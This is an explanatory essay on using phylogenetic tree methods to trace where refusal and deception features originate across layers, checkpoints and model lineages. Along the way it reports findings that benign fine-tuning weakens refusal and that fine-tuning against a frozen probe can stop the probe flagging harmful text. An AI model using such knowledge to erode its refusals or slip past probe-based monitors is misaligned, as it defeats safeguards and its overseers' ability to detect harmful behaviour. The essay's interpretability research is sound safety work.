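# Tracing where refusal and deception features originate in a neural network, using methods from phylogenetics

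## The question and the terms it borrows from evolutionary biology

Phylogenetics is the branch of biology that reconstructs lines of descent. Biologists use it to work out which species share an ancestor, what that ancestor was like, and whether a trait two species share was inherited from one source or arose twice. Language models also have lines of descent. A developer trains a network on text, saves copies along the way, and trains it further until it behaves as an assistant. Other people then download the assistant and train it again for their own purposes. Researchers who want to know where a safety-relevant trait comes from, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests or to deceive, face a question much like the biologist's, and some have started to borrow the biologist's terms.

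Refusal is the clearest example. An assistant declines when asked how to rob a bank, but its predecessor, which had only learned to continue text, may well not. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared successive versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The earliest version refused few of the harmful prompts, and the four later ones refused nearly all of them. Did the later training create refusal, or did it use something already in the network?

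Answering this question requires looking inside the network, because counting refusals is not enough. Some models refuse quite often even before chat training. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three such models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, against 90% for their chat versions. The rate also depends on minor details. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a network without assistant training gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its reply opened with "Okay", but to 0.2% when a blank line came before the same word. Since a blank line changes the results that much, the network probably contains something relevant to refusal that its default behaviour does not show.

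### What there is to trace inside a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens in a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a code for the token. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final version. The numbers in the vector at a given point are called activations. In OLMo 2 1B, the vector is 2,048 numbers long and passes through 16 layers. Activations differ with every input, whereas the weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the layers, stay fixed once training ends.

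The weights start random. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, measures how badly the network predicted a batch of text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces the base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, then preference training, which pushes the model toward the answers that raters preferred.

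A feature, in this setting, is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents in its activations. Many features seem to correspond to directions, meaning vectors along which one can read the feature or change it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed one for refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the residual stream over each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracted:

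r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The vector r points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. Adding it to the activations of a harmless request made the models refuse. The method is weak for questions of origin because r captures anything that differs between the two sets of requests, whether the harm in the request or the model's preparation to decline it.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a dictionary with a very large number of entries and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders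 on 11 varieties of refusal, each with its own direction, and found a core of entries shared by all the varieties and others specific to each.

These tools let a researcher ask a more exact question: which layer first computes the feature for a given request, which checkpoint first contains it, or which ancestor in a family of models first had it. The evolutionary terms fit checkpoints and families of models better than layers, which run one after another on every request and have no descent in the biological sense.

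### Trees, characters and kinds of similarity

An evolutionary tree is a diagram of descent. Its tips, or leaves, are the species under study. Branches run back from the tips and meet at nodes, which represent common ancestors, and the deepest node is the root (Gregory, 2008, *Understanding Evolutionary Trees*). Only the order of branching shows how closely species are related. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021), the lungfish is more closely related to a frog than to a pufferfish because its line meets the frog's at a more recent node.

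On a tree of models, a base model can be the root and its fine-tuned versions the leaves. The ancestor is often still available, an advantage biologists usually lack. For example, *PhyloLM* (2024), which applied tree-building to language models, could analyze Mistral 7B alongside its descendants OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha.

A character is a trait that one can compare across the leaves, and a character state is the form it takes in one of them. Fur color is a character of bears, and black and white are two of its states. For models, the character might be a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, with the states "present" and "absent". Deciding whether two organisms have the same character is difficult, and biologists still argue about how to do it.

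Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. In an example from NCSE's *What is Homology?*, the bones of a bat's wing and a human hand have the same arrangement because bats and humans inherited it from one ancestor. Convergence is similarity that arose independently from different starting material. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* gives the wings of insects and bats as a standard case. In parallelism, which lies between the two, relatives acquire the same trait separately through changes to the same inherited material. Sticklebacks, small fish of the northern seas, are an example. According to *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss*, more than 100 freshwater populations, each founded independently by marine ancestors, have reduced or lost their pelvic spines. This happened mostly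 through repeated deletion of one stretch of DNA that controls the gene *pitx1*. Biologists count the deletions as separate events because they differ in size, according to *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution*.

Biologists disagree about how to distinguish parallelism from convergence. In *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026) describe two rival criteria. One is whether the similar traits started from the same ancestral state, for instance whether two pink flowers both descend from yellow ones. The other is whether the mechanisms behind the traits are homologous. Scossa and colleagues consider both inadequate and prefer to use "convergence" for every independent origin. For language models, the finer distinction seems worth keeping. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model start from identical weights, so their ancestral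 state is known, and experiments can test whether both rounds of fine-tuning altered the same inherited part.

The answer can also depend on the level of comparison. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, but as structures for flight they are analogous, meaning similar in function without a shared origin. Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs* describes the anatomy. Refusal could easily be similar, with two assistants inheriting a representation of harm from their base model but separately learning to link it to refusal. The question of whether refusal is inherited would then have no single answer.

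### What an answer is good for

The most immediate use of this tracing is repair. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken an assistant's refusals, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different faults could cause this. The network may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case the repair has to restore that distinction. Or it may distinguish them as well as before but refuse less, in which case the fault lies in whatever turns the distinction into a refusal.

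To find out which, they fitted linear probes on eight chat models, froze them, and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned descendants. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in every descendant as in the original, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, however, the descendants with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. Retraining these models to recognise harm would therefore be misdirected. The result covers supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it concerns what a probe can detect.

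Where a feature originates also bears on which training stage to work on and whether the feature will last. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflection on safety to pretraining, whereas developers tend to address refusal in post-training. In the base models, before any fine-tuning, the success rate of attacks fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant of the method. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested how such an early intervention holds up in later training. Refusal rates fell by 6.8 percentage points during preference training in models that had seen safety data in the last stretch of pretraining, and by 9.1 points in models that had seen ordinary web text instead. The gap is modest, though it held on average over three training runs, and it suggests that the stage at which a model sees safety data affects how well its refusals survive later training.

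A company that has built a probe to detect some feature in one model would like to know whether it will work on related models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the truthfulness direction was much the same in base and post-trained models and transferred between them, but the refusal direction differed and transferred poorly from base to assistant models. A detector may also work at only one position in the text. The frozen probe of Cao and colleagues, used with its original threshold, missed at most 3% of harmful requests when it read the end of the request. When it read the position just before the answer, it missed a median of 39% in the models with weakened refusal.

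### Saphra's argument from training history

Most research on how language models work internally examines models that have finished training. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that this leaves the field with appealing explanations it cannot check. Her opening example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans believed that a cuckoo honoured another bird by laying an egg in its nest, and only the evolutionary history of such parasites made clear that the host was being tricked. Researchers can misread a structure in a trained network in the same way. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, with a function early in training and none now. It may have helped something else develop, or it may be a by-product that never had a function.

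Saphra had met this problem in her own work. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers from different random starts and found that they fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs got trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might instead have held slower runs that were still moving towards the better one. They needed the intermediate checkpoints to distinguish these explanations, and they found a mixture. Models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others moved to a different cluster. She therefore proposes only that researchers repeat whatever analysis they run on the final checkpoint on several earlier ones.

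She restated the case in 2025 in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, adapting a famous line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." She says other researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Her best evidence concerns image classifiers, in which single neurons often respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though they look indispensable.

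That example is persuasive, but it took an intervention to settle it. Checkpoints alone might have shown the neurons and the performance rising together, which would have suggested the wrong conclusion. Saphra accepts that causal claims need experiments, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a given property, need no training history at all. This narrows her thesis, but it still applies to the puzzle about refusal. Examining a finished assistant can show that it refuses by way of a certain direction, but not whether post-training created that direction or used one that already existed. In practice, this history is hard to study because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers can hardly ever compare more than one training run of a large model.

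### Where the analogy fails

Gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution", as Saphra says, and the difference is a bigger problem for borrowing biology's methods than for borrowing its terms. Natural selection acts on a population of varied individuals, and each generation differs from the last because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent changes a single network, which doesn't compete or reproduce. It uses the error to calculate how to change each weight, rather than relying on chance variations that happen to be useful.

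The checkpoints of a single training run form a line with no branches, and a researcher who has them can look for the feature directly, without a tree. Branching begins when people copy a set of weights and train the copies differently. Descent is then, if anything, more literal than in biology, because the child starts as an exact duplicate of its parent.

A worse difficulty is that similar pressures produce similar traits in separate lines, and those similarities look like inheritance. Biologists who reconstruct ancestry therefore prefer characters that selection barely affects. Refusal is close to the worst character by that standard. Developers train for it on purpose, often on sample refusals that open with the same few words, so its presence in two models is weak evidence of a common source. Models can also acquire traits from models they don't descend from, somewhat as bacteria acquire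 genes from their neighbours. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* raises the possibility that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 picked up refusals from ChatGPT's output in their pretraining text, though LLaMA 1, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests.

In the F1000Research opinion article *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, Kist (2026) proposes applying the terms homology and analogy to network architectures, the layouts of layers and connections. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image classifiers that share a blueprint, would count as homologues. Convolutional networks and vision transformers would count as analogues because they both classify images but have quite different designs. Researchers could use a measure of structural similarity to arrange all of these networks in a family tree. Kist calls the comparison with biology "conceptual rather than literal". Both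 reviewers approved the article with reservations.

The proposal operates at the wrong level for tracing refusal. A base model and its assistant normally have the same architecture, and the assistant inherits the base model's weights. In Kist's own example, one small network with a fixed layout can compute AND, OR or XOR, depending only on its weights.

*PhyloLM* comes closer because it compares trained models, and it correctly recovered the known relations among five members of the Mistral family. However, its trees show how whole models are related and do not trace features inside them. The next step is ancestral-state reconstruction, which infers an ancestor's character state from its descendants' states, a tree and a model of how the character changes. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied it to a refusal or deception feature.

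## Settling what descends from what

Ancestral-state reconstruction starts from a tree, so applying it to refusal requires first knowing what descends from what. This is not obvious, because layers, checkpoints and model families each have a different kind of succession, and only families branch.

### Layers, checkpoints and families

Layers are steps of one computation. Layer 9 reads what layers 1 to 8 have added to the residual stream, but its weights are not an altered copy of layer 8's. Both sets of weights began as separate random numbers and changed together during training. A feature that first appears at layer 9 has causes in the earlier layers but no ancestors there, so tree-building and ancestral-state reconstruction don't apply. Researchers who match features between layers do share one problem with biologists, which is deciding when structures in two places count as the same.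 Model builders sometimes deepen a network by inserting a copy of a block of layers, and in that case each copied layer does descend from its original, much as a duplicated gene does.

Checkpoints descend from one another in a single line, so there is no tree to infer. If the developer did not save a particular checkpoint, the nearest saved ones on either side narrow down what it was like. The molecular clock might help here. It is the assumption in phylogenetics that genetic differences build up at a steady rate and so measure time. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) reports something like a clock in the checkpoints of Pythia-410M, a small open model. The squared distance between a checkpoint's weights and the final weights was almost proportional to the sum of the remaining learning rates (roughly, the sizes of the training steps), with an R² of 0.98. Such a clock could show where in its run a stray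 checkpoint belongs, but it can't date a feature, because a feature may appear suddenly while the weights as a whole change at their usual rate.

Ritch also compared two Pythia runs that started from identical weights and trained on nearly the same text. The distance in *Spanner* is an angle with a maximum of about 1.57, and unrelated networks are close to that maximum. The two runs were 0.38 apart after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000, and 1.55 at the end of training, after 143,000. A common random start is technically a common ancestor, but by this measure it is barely detectable after training, and it contains no learned features to inherit.

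Phylogenetic methods suit families of models much better, because a researcher can mark on the tree which models have a feature and infer its state in any missing ancestor. Somebody made each of these models from a particular starting point, so in principle researchers shouldn't have to infer the tree. But Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lets uploaders leave the parent field blank and doesn't check what they enter. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that over 60% of the site's models lacked information about their heritage. Existing records can also be wrong. Ritch found a published benchmark for lineage methods that lists one Nemotron model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, while the model's documentation names a different parent.

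### Trees from outputs

*PhyloLM* is the most literal borrowing from genetics, and it needs only a model's outputs. It treats a prompt as a gene and the token that follows as an allele, meaning one variant of that gene. It uses about 128 prompts, each a line of mathematical text or code cut off partway. The prompts must allow different continuations, so "May the force be with" would be useless because every model continues it with "you". Sampling 32 continuations of every prompt from each model gives an estimate of how often the model produces each one. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison uses the first four characters of each continuation.

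The similarity of two models A and B is

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(t|c) P_B(t|c) / √( Σ P_A(t|c)² × Σ P_B(t|c)² )

where the sums run over all prompts c and continuations t. Suppose there is one prompt, which A continues with "the" half the time and "a" half the time, while B always chooses "the". Then S is 0.5 / √0.5, or about 0.71. The distance is −log S, here about 0.35, and it is zero for models that behave identically.

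An algorithm called neighbour joining turns the table of distances into a tree. It starts with every model attached to one central point, then picks the pair whose joining would make the whole tree shortest. It connects the two through a new node, treats that node as a single item, and repeats until the tree is complete. The new nodes stand for hypothetical ancestors, and every real model ends up at a leaf. This suits species, but not a set of models that includes an ancestor such as Mistral 7B, because the algorithm places the ancestor at a leaf too. The successful test on the Mistral family avoided this problem by using five models that had no descendants in the set.

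Neighbour joining also doesn't locate the tree's root, its oldest point. When *PhyloLM* used prompts made of code, its Mistral tree had the right shape but the root in the wrong place. *LLM DNA* (2025), which also builds its tree by neighbour joining, puts the root at the midpoint of the longest path between two leaves. This is reasonable if all lineages change at about the same speed, but the resulting tree suggests that the Qwen and Gemma families changed faster than Llama, which makes the midpoint hard to trust.

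A worse problem for tracing refusal is that models can behave alike without being related. *PhyloLM* placed OPT, Pythia and a Falcon model near one another even though they share no weights, apparently because their developers had trained them on similar web text. Ritch found that *PhyloLM*'s distances also tend to be small between unrelated models from the same laboratory. If two companies separately train their assistants on similar refusals, a tree based on outputs might group the assistants together, and refusal would then appear to have arisen once, in their common ancestor. This reasoning would be circular, because the tree would be based partly on the similarity under investigation.

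### Trees from weights

Weights give better evidence of descent because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. MoTHer, a method by Horwitz and colleagues, first measures the Euclidean distance between two models' weights in each layer and averages the results. In a test family of 21 image models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps separating two models on the true tree. But distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent.

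MoTHer infers which model descends from which using kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has more extreme values. Horwitz and colleagues observed that extreme weights became more common during broad pretraining and less common during fine-tuning. When three models form a line from grandparent to child, the two closest pairs are the links, and the model with the highest kurtosis is the grandparent. For larger families, the method adds a penalty to any link whose direction contradicts the kurtosis, then finds the directed tree with the smallest total. Unlike neighbour joining, MoTHer can put a real model at an internal node.

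On 105 image models from five families, all made with ordinary fine-tuning, MoTHer got 94% of the links right, including their direction. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, labeling version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling. The user has to supply each model's training stage, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions during pretraining and fine-tuning. The method also handles only models with one parent.

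Inferring which of two related models is the parent seems to be the error-prone step. In *Neural Phylogeny*, Yu and Wang (2025) tried a simpler clue, the overall size (norm) of the weights. They proved that the norm grows during training under simplifying assumptions, so the parent should be the model with the smaller norm. This rule picked the right parent in 95–97% of Stable Diffusion pairs and 88.57% of Llama 2 pairs, but only 58.01% of Llama 3 pairs, where chance is 50%. A detector trained for the task did better, but the Llama 3 result shows that a clue to direction may not carry over between model families. Getting the direction wrong is a serious error when tracing refusal, because a model that lost the feature would be mistaken for one where it originated.

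A different error occurs when someone passes off a model's grandparent as its parent. A feature that arose in the real parent would then be attributed to the wrong round of training. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a test that checks whether the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge fine-tuning removed add up to the claimed parent's knowledge.

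### Trees from inherited fit to training data

MoTHer needs a model's weights, which companies often keep private. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE-Edge, which needs only the probabilities a model assigns to given text. Fine-tuning on a set of examples makes the answers in those examples more probable. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it should keep most of this increase and add its own from further fine-tuning.

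Let S_m be the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the correct answer of an example. For a task τ, the deviation of m from a supposed parent f is the mean difference over the examples of that task:

δ_τ(f → m) = mean of (S_m − S_f)

If f really is the parent, the deviation should be large for the one task that the child has just learned and close to zero for all others. The score of the link rewards this pattern:

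s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest deviations, and δ_min is the smallest, which may be negative.

In an invented example, model A is a base model fine-tuned on maths, and model B is A fine-tuned on translation. The average log-probabilities for maths are −2.0 in the base model, −1.2 in A and −1.3 in B, which has lost a little of A's gain. For translation they are −1.8, −1.8 and −1.0. These numbers give the following deviations and scores.

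| Supposed link | Maths | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → A | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| A → B | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| Base → B | +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.1 |
| B → A | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

The link from the base model to B scores badly because B has improved on two tasks, which suggests a missing step. The link from B to A scores worse still because A is much poorer at translation. TRACE-Edge then looks for the tree with the highest total score. The true chain, base to A to B, scores 1.5. Making both models children of the base scores 0.9, and the chain from base to B to A scores −0.6.

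Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees grown from three base models and seven tasks. The method found the right parent 74% of the time, against a chance level of about 17% in a seven-model tree. Other baselines were harder to beat than chance. Calling every model a child of the root would have been right 32% of the time, and a tree based on output similarity, with the true root supplied, reached 62%. A variant called TRACE-Set, which looks for a candidate that has learned every task but one, reached 84%.

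All these figures depend on having the examples used in fine-tuning. With fresh examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge fell to 56% and the output-based tree to 51%. The improvement that passes from parent to child therefore appears to be largely memory of particular examples. Few companies publish their refusal data, so an outsider studying refusal would usually have to use fresh examples and accept the lower accuracy. An outsider who has the weights has little reason to do so, because a tree based on weight distance recovered every link in the same tests, though this ignores the direction of descent.

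TRACE-Edge also needs a list of every task used in the family and access to every model in it. The second requirement is awkward because ancestral-state reconstruction is most useful when an ancestor is missing. In the example above, removing A would leave B attached directly to the base model with a score of 0.1. The low score is a sign that something may be wrong, but the tree would show one round of fine-tuning when there were two.

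### How traits change from parent to child

Once the links are in place, a researcher can count what changes along them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest study of the kind, using the parents that uploaders had declared. They compared the metadata and model cards (the documentation pages that come with models) of related models. They also tracked each model's licence, supported languages and task, such as translation or text generation. They counted a mutation when the child's entry differed from the parent's.

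Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected. But two children of the same model were also more similar to each other than either was to the parent. If each child had changed at random, the two would have differed more from each other than from the parent, so they must have changed mostly in the same direction.

Individual traits also changed mostly in one direction. The licence differed between parent and child in about 15% of 320,065 pairs. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licences in which 84% of the changes ran the same way, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones. Tasks changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. The range of supported languages shrank towards English alone.

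These traits are labels that people type in, and a licence can change without any change to the network, so the study does not provide evidence about how features inside models behave. The reason for the pattern probably does carry over to features. People who fine-tune models use similar recipes for similar purposes, and a common recipe could strengthen or weaken refusal in many descendants independently. Such one-way change makes an ancestor harder to infer from its descendants, since they may all have moved away from it in the same direction.

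### Models with two parents

Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of these comparisons. Merging, which they compare to sexual reproduction, combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training, often by a weighted average. They found merges much rarer than other kinds of derivation, but a merged model does not fit on a tree because it has more than one parent.

The parents leave a readable trace. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, start from the fact that most merging methods produce something close to a weighted sum:

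y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is a sample of the merged model's weights, the x's are the weights at the same positions in the candidate parents, and the α's are the parents' shares. Ordinary regression fails because models fine-tuned from one base are almost identical, so their contributions can't be separated. Requiring the shares to add up to one solves this, because the shared base can then be subtracted from every model. That leaves only the changes from each round of fine-tuning, which tend to point in very different directions. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares came within 0.011 of the true ones.

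When tracing a feature in a merged model, how much each parent contributed overall may matter less than which parent supplied each part. Some merges mix the parents in different proportions at different layers. In an extreme case, Ritch joined the first 14 layers of the assistant version of Qwen3-1.7B to the last 14 of its base version. If such a model recognised harm in its early layers and turned that into a refusal in later ones, the two halves of the mechanism would have different parents. A tree cannot record this. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps its records tree-like by assigning each merged model only its most downloaded parent. This suits the paper's aim of counting chains of reuse, but that parent may not be the one that supplied refusal.

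One test of whether distances are compatible with a tree compares models four at a time. Four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal. Merging models can make these two sums unequal. Biologists who find unequal sums, for example among hybrid plants, may instead draw a network, where separate lines of descent can rejoin. Noisy measurements also make the sums unequal, so a small difference is only weak evidence of merging.

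### Traits that pass without shared weights

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's behavior, including how it refuses, without inheriting any of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir state that no analysis of weights can detect this. Distillation can also hide real descent. Llama-3.2-1B came from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning, which removes parts of a network, followed by long distillation. Ritch measured a distance of 1.565 between them, nearly the value for unrelated models.

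When two models have unrelated weights but unusually similar outputs, one may have been distilled from the other, or both may have been trained on some of the same text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify a student model's teacher by using the student's own earlier version as a reference, so that habits it already had aren't attributed to the teacher. Clean test cases were difficult to find because most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. Its experiments therefore mainly use model families from different American companies, where legal constraints limit the practice.

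A trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect, argued that when the two models start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any data also makes the student more like the teacher in other respects. They found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, so it seemed that only closely related models could pass on traits this way.

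Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start isn't necessary. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. They gave each teacher a favourite animal and measured how much more probable that animal became in the student than in a matched control. The medians below cover only the students that beat every control.

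| Student and teacher (Pythia) | Runs that beat every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In Pythia, traits transfer more strongly between models that share initial weights, even though two runs from the same initial weights soon look almost unrelated by weight distance. In the same experiment on OLMo models, pairs that shared only their initial weights had no advantage. Median transfer was 9.6 points within one model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for every other combination. Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.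 The effect also appeared when Tang and colleagues updated all the weights by plain gradient descent, which contradicts the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small addition to frozen weights.

These results concern preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in very small base models. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed training so long that it damaged the student's language ability. It is unknown whether refusal or deception would pass between unrelated models in this way. But subliminal learning does mean that a trait shared by two models can't be attributed to inheritance just because the student's training data never mentioned it.

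*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes recording descent as a directed graph whose links each represent a change of weights and are labeled with the data used. For tracing features, it would make sense to add a separate kind of link from teacher to student. A researcher could then apply tree methods to the parts of the graph where every model has one parent and no known teacher, and treat any resemblance to a model outside those parts as possible borrowing.

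## Defining a feature so that it can be recognised again

Marking refusal on a tree of models requires a rule for when measurements in two of them count as the same character. Two studies of the same pair of models show how much the answer depends on the rule. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant its developer made from it. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and the two directions were very different. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did the same kind of subtraction in the same two models and got directions only 24° apart.

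Both results can be right, because the two studies measured different things. Du and colleagues considered every layer and token position and kept the direction with the most effect on refusal. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the request and chose layers where safe and unsafe requests were easy to tell apart. The first procedure probably finds how the model prepares to refuse, and the second how it represents a request as harmful. This would fit the results of Cao, Lyu and colleagues, whose frozen probes kept working at the end of the request in fine-tuned models but did much worse just before the answer. Whether the assistant appears to have inherited "refusal" from its base model could therefore depend on where in the text one looks.

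### Four definitions

A difference-of-means direction, which both studies used, is easy to compute, but comparing such directions by angle can make a surviving feature look lost. Tsatsos compared four base models with two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but most of the 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether the prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. A few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values that dominate the calculation, and in one family this made the raw cosine range from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the prompts. To prevent this, Tsatsos divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model.

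A frozen probe is less sensitive to rotation because it measures only the part of the activation along its own weights. Tsatsos scored probes by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one. The base models' probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93, and applying them unchanged to the successors changed the AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. But a frozen probe can miss a feature that is still there. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning shifted harmful and harmless activations together across a frozen probe's threshold. The probe stopped flagging harmful text, although a new probe could still have separated it from harmless text.

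A frozen probe can also track something other than the intended feature. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On these prompts, the probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. If such a probe works throughout a family of models, the shared feature may partly be a sensitivity to alarming words.

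A refitted probe is trained afresh on each model. It usually scores higher than a frozen one (0.930 against 0.897 on the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B) because it adapts to changes in how the model represents the information. This adaptation also makes it weak evidence that two models share the same feature. It shows only that the information is present somewhere in the activations, and the probes for two models may use unrelated directions. In a lineage, refitted probes could place the origin of refusal far too early, at the first checkpoint whose activations distinguish the vocabulary of harmful requests from that of harmless ones. They are most useful alongside frozen probes. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information has survived in a changed form. If both fail, the model has probably lost the information or represents it in a way that no linear probe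 can detect.

The fourth definition is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Here the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what the feature is. One option is to train a single dictionary and apply it to every model in the lineage. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this for successive checkpoints and defined the drift of an entry as the change in its average activation, ā, between the first checkpoint and the last:

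Δ = ā(last) − ā(first)

The entry is then the same by construction, but a dictionary trained on the ancestor may have no entry for a feature that only a descendant has, and it may represent the descendant's activations poorly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B with four fine-tuned versions of it. The raw activations stayed very similar, with cosines above 0.96, while the entries that a frozen dictionary assigned to them diverged steeply as fine-tuning went on. The cosines may overstate the similarity if a few very large coordinates dominate them, as Tsatsos found elsewhere. Even so, if an entry in a frozen dictionary stops activating, the model hasn't necessarily lost the feature.

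The other option is to train a separate dictionary for each model and match entries across them, which requires a criterion for when two entries count as the same.

### Firing, direction and effect

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes how active each entry is on a given token, and the decoder holds the direction that each entry adds in proportion to that activity. Two entries can therefore be alike in when they fire, which direction they add, or how removing them changes the model's output.

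Activation correlation measures the first. Let a(x) and b(x) be the activations of two entries on input x, and ā and b̄ their averages:

ρ = Σ (a(x) − ā)(b(x) − b̄) / √( Σ (a(x) − ā)² × Σ (b(x) − b̄)² )

where the sums run over the inputs. It is 1 if the entries rise and fall together in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Decoder cosine measures the second. For decoder directions d and e,

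cos(d, e) = d · e / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Researchers mostly use the cosine, because it takes little compute and needs no data. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives a reason to compare the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's, which is that the encoder's weights must also avoid interference from other entries, whereas the decoder's determine the entry's downstream effect. But the cosine is only meaningful if both directions are in the same space. This is roughly true of a parent and a lightly fine-tuned child, but not of models trained from different random starts, whose activation spaces differ by what looks like a random rotation, according to *Features of SAEs are universal*. Correlation doesn't require a shared space, and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* (2024) used it to pair features of different language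 models.

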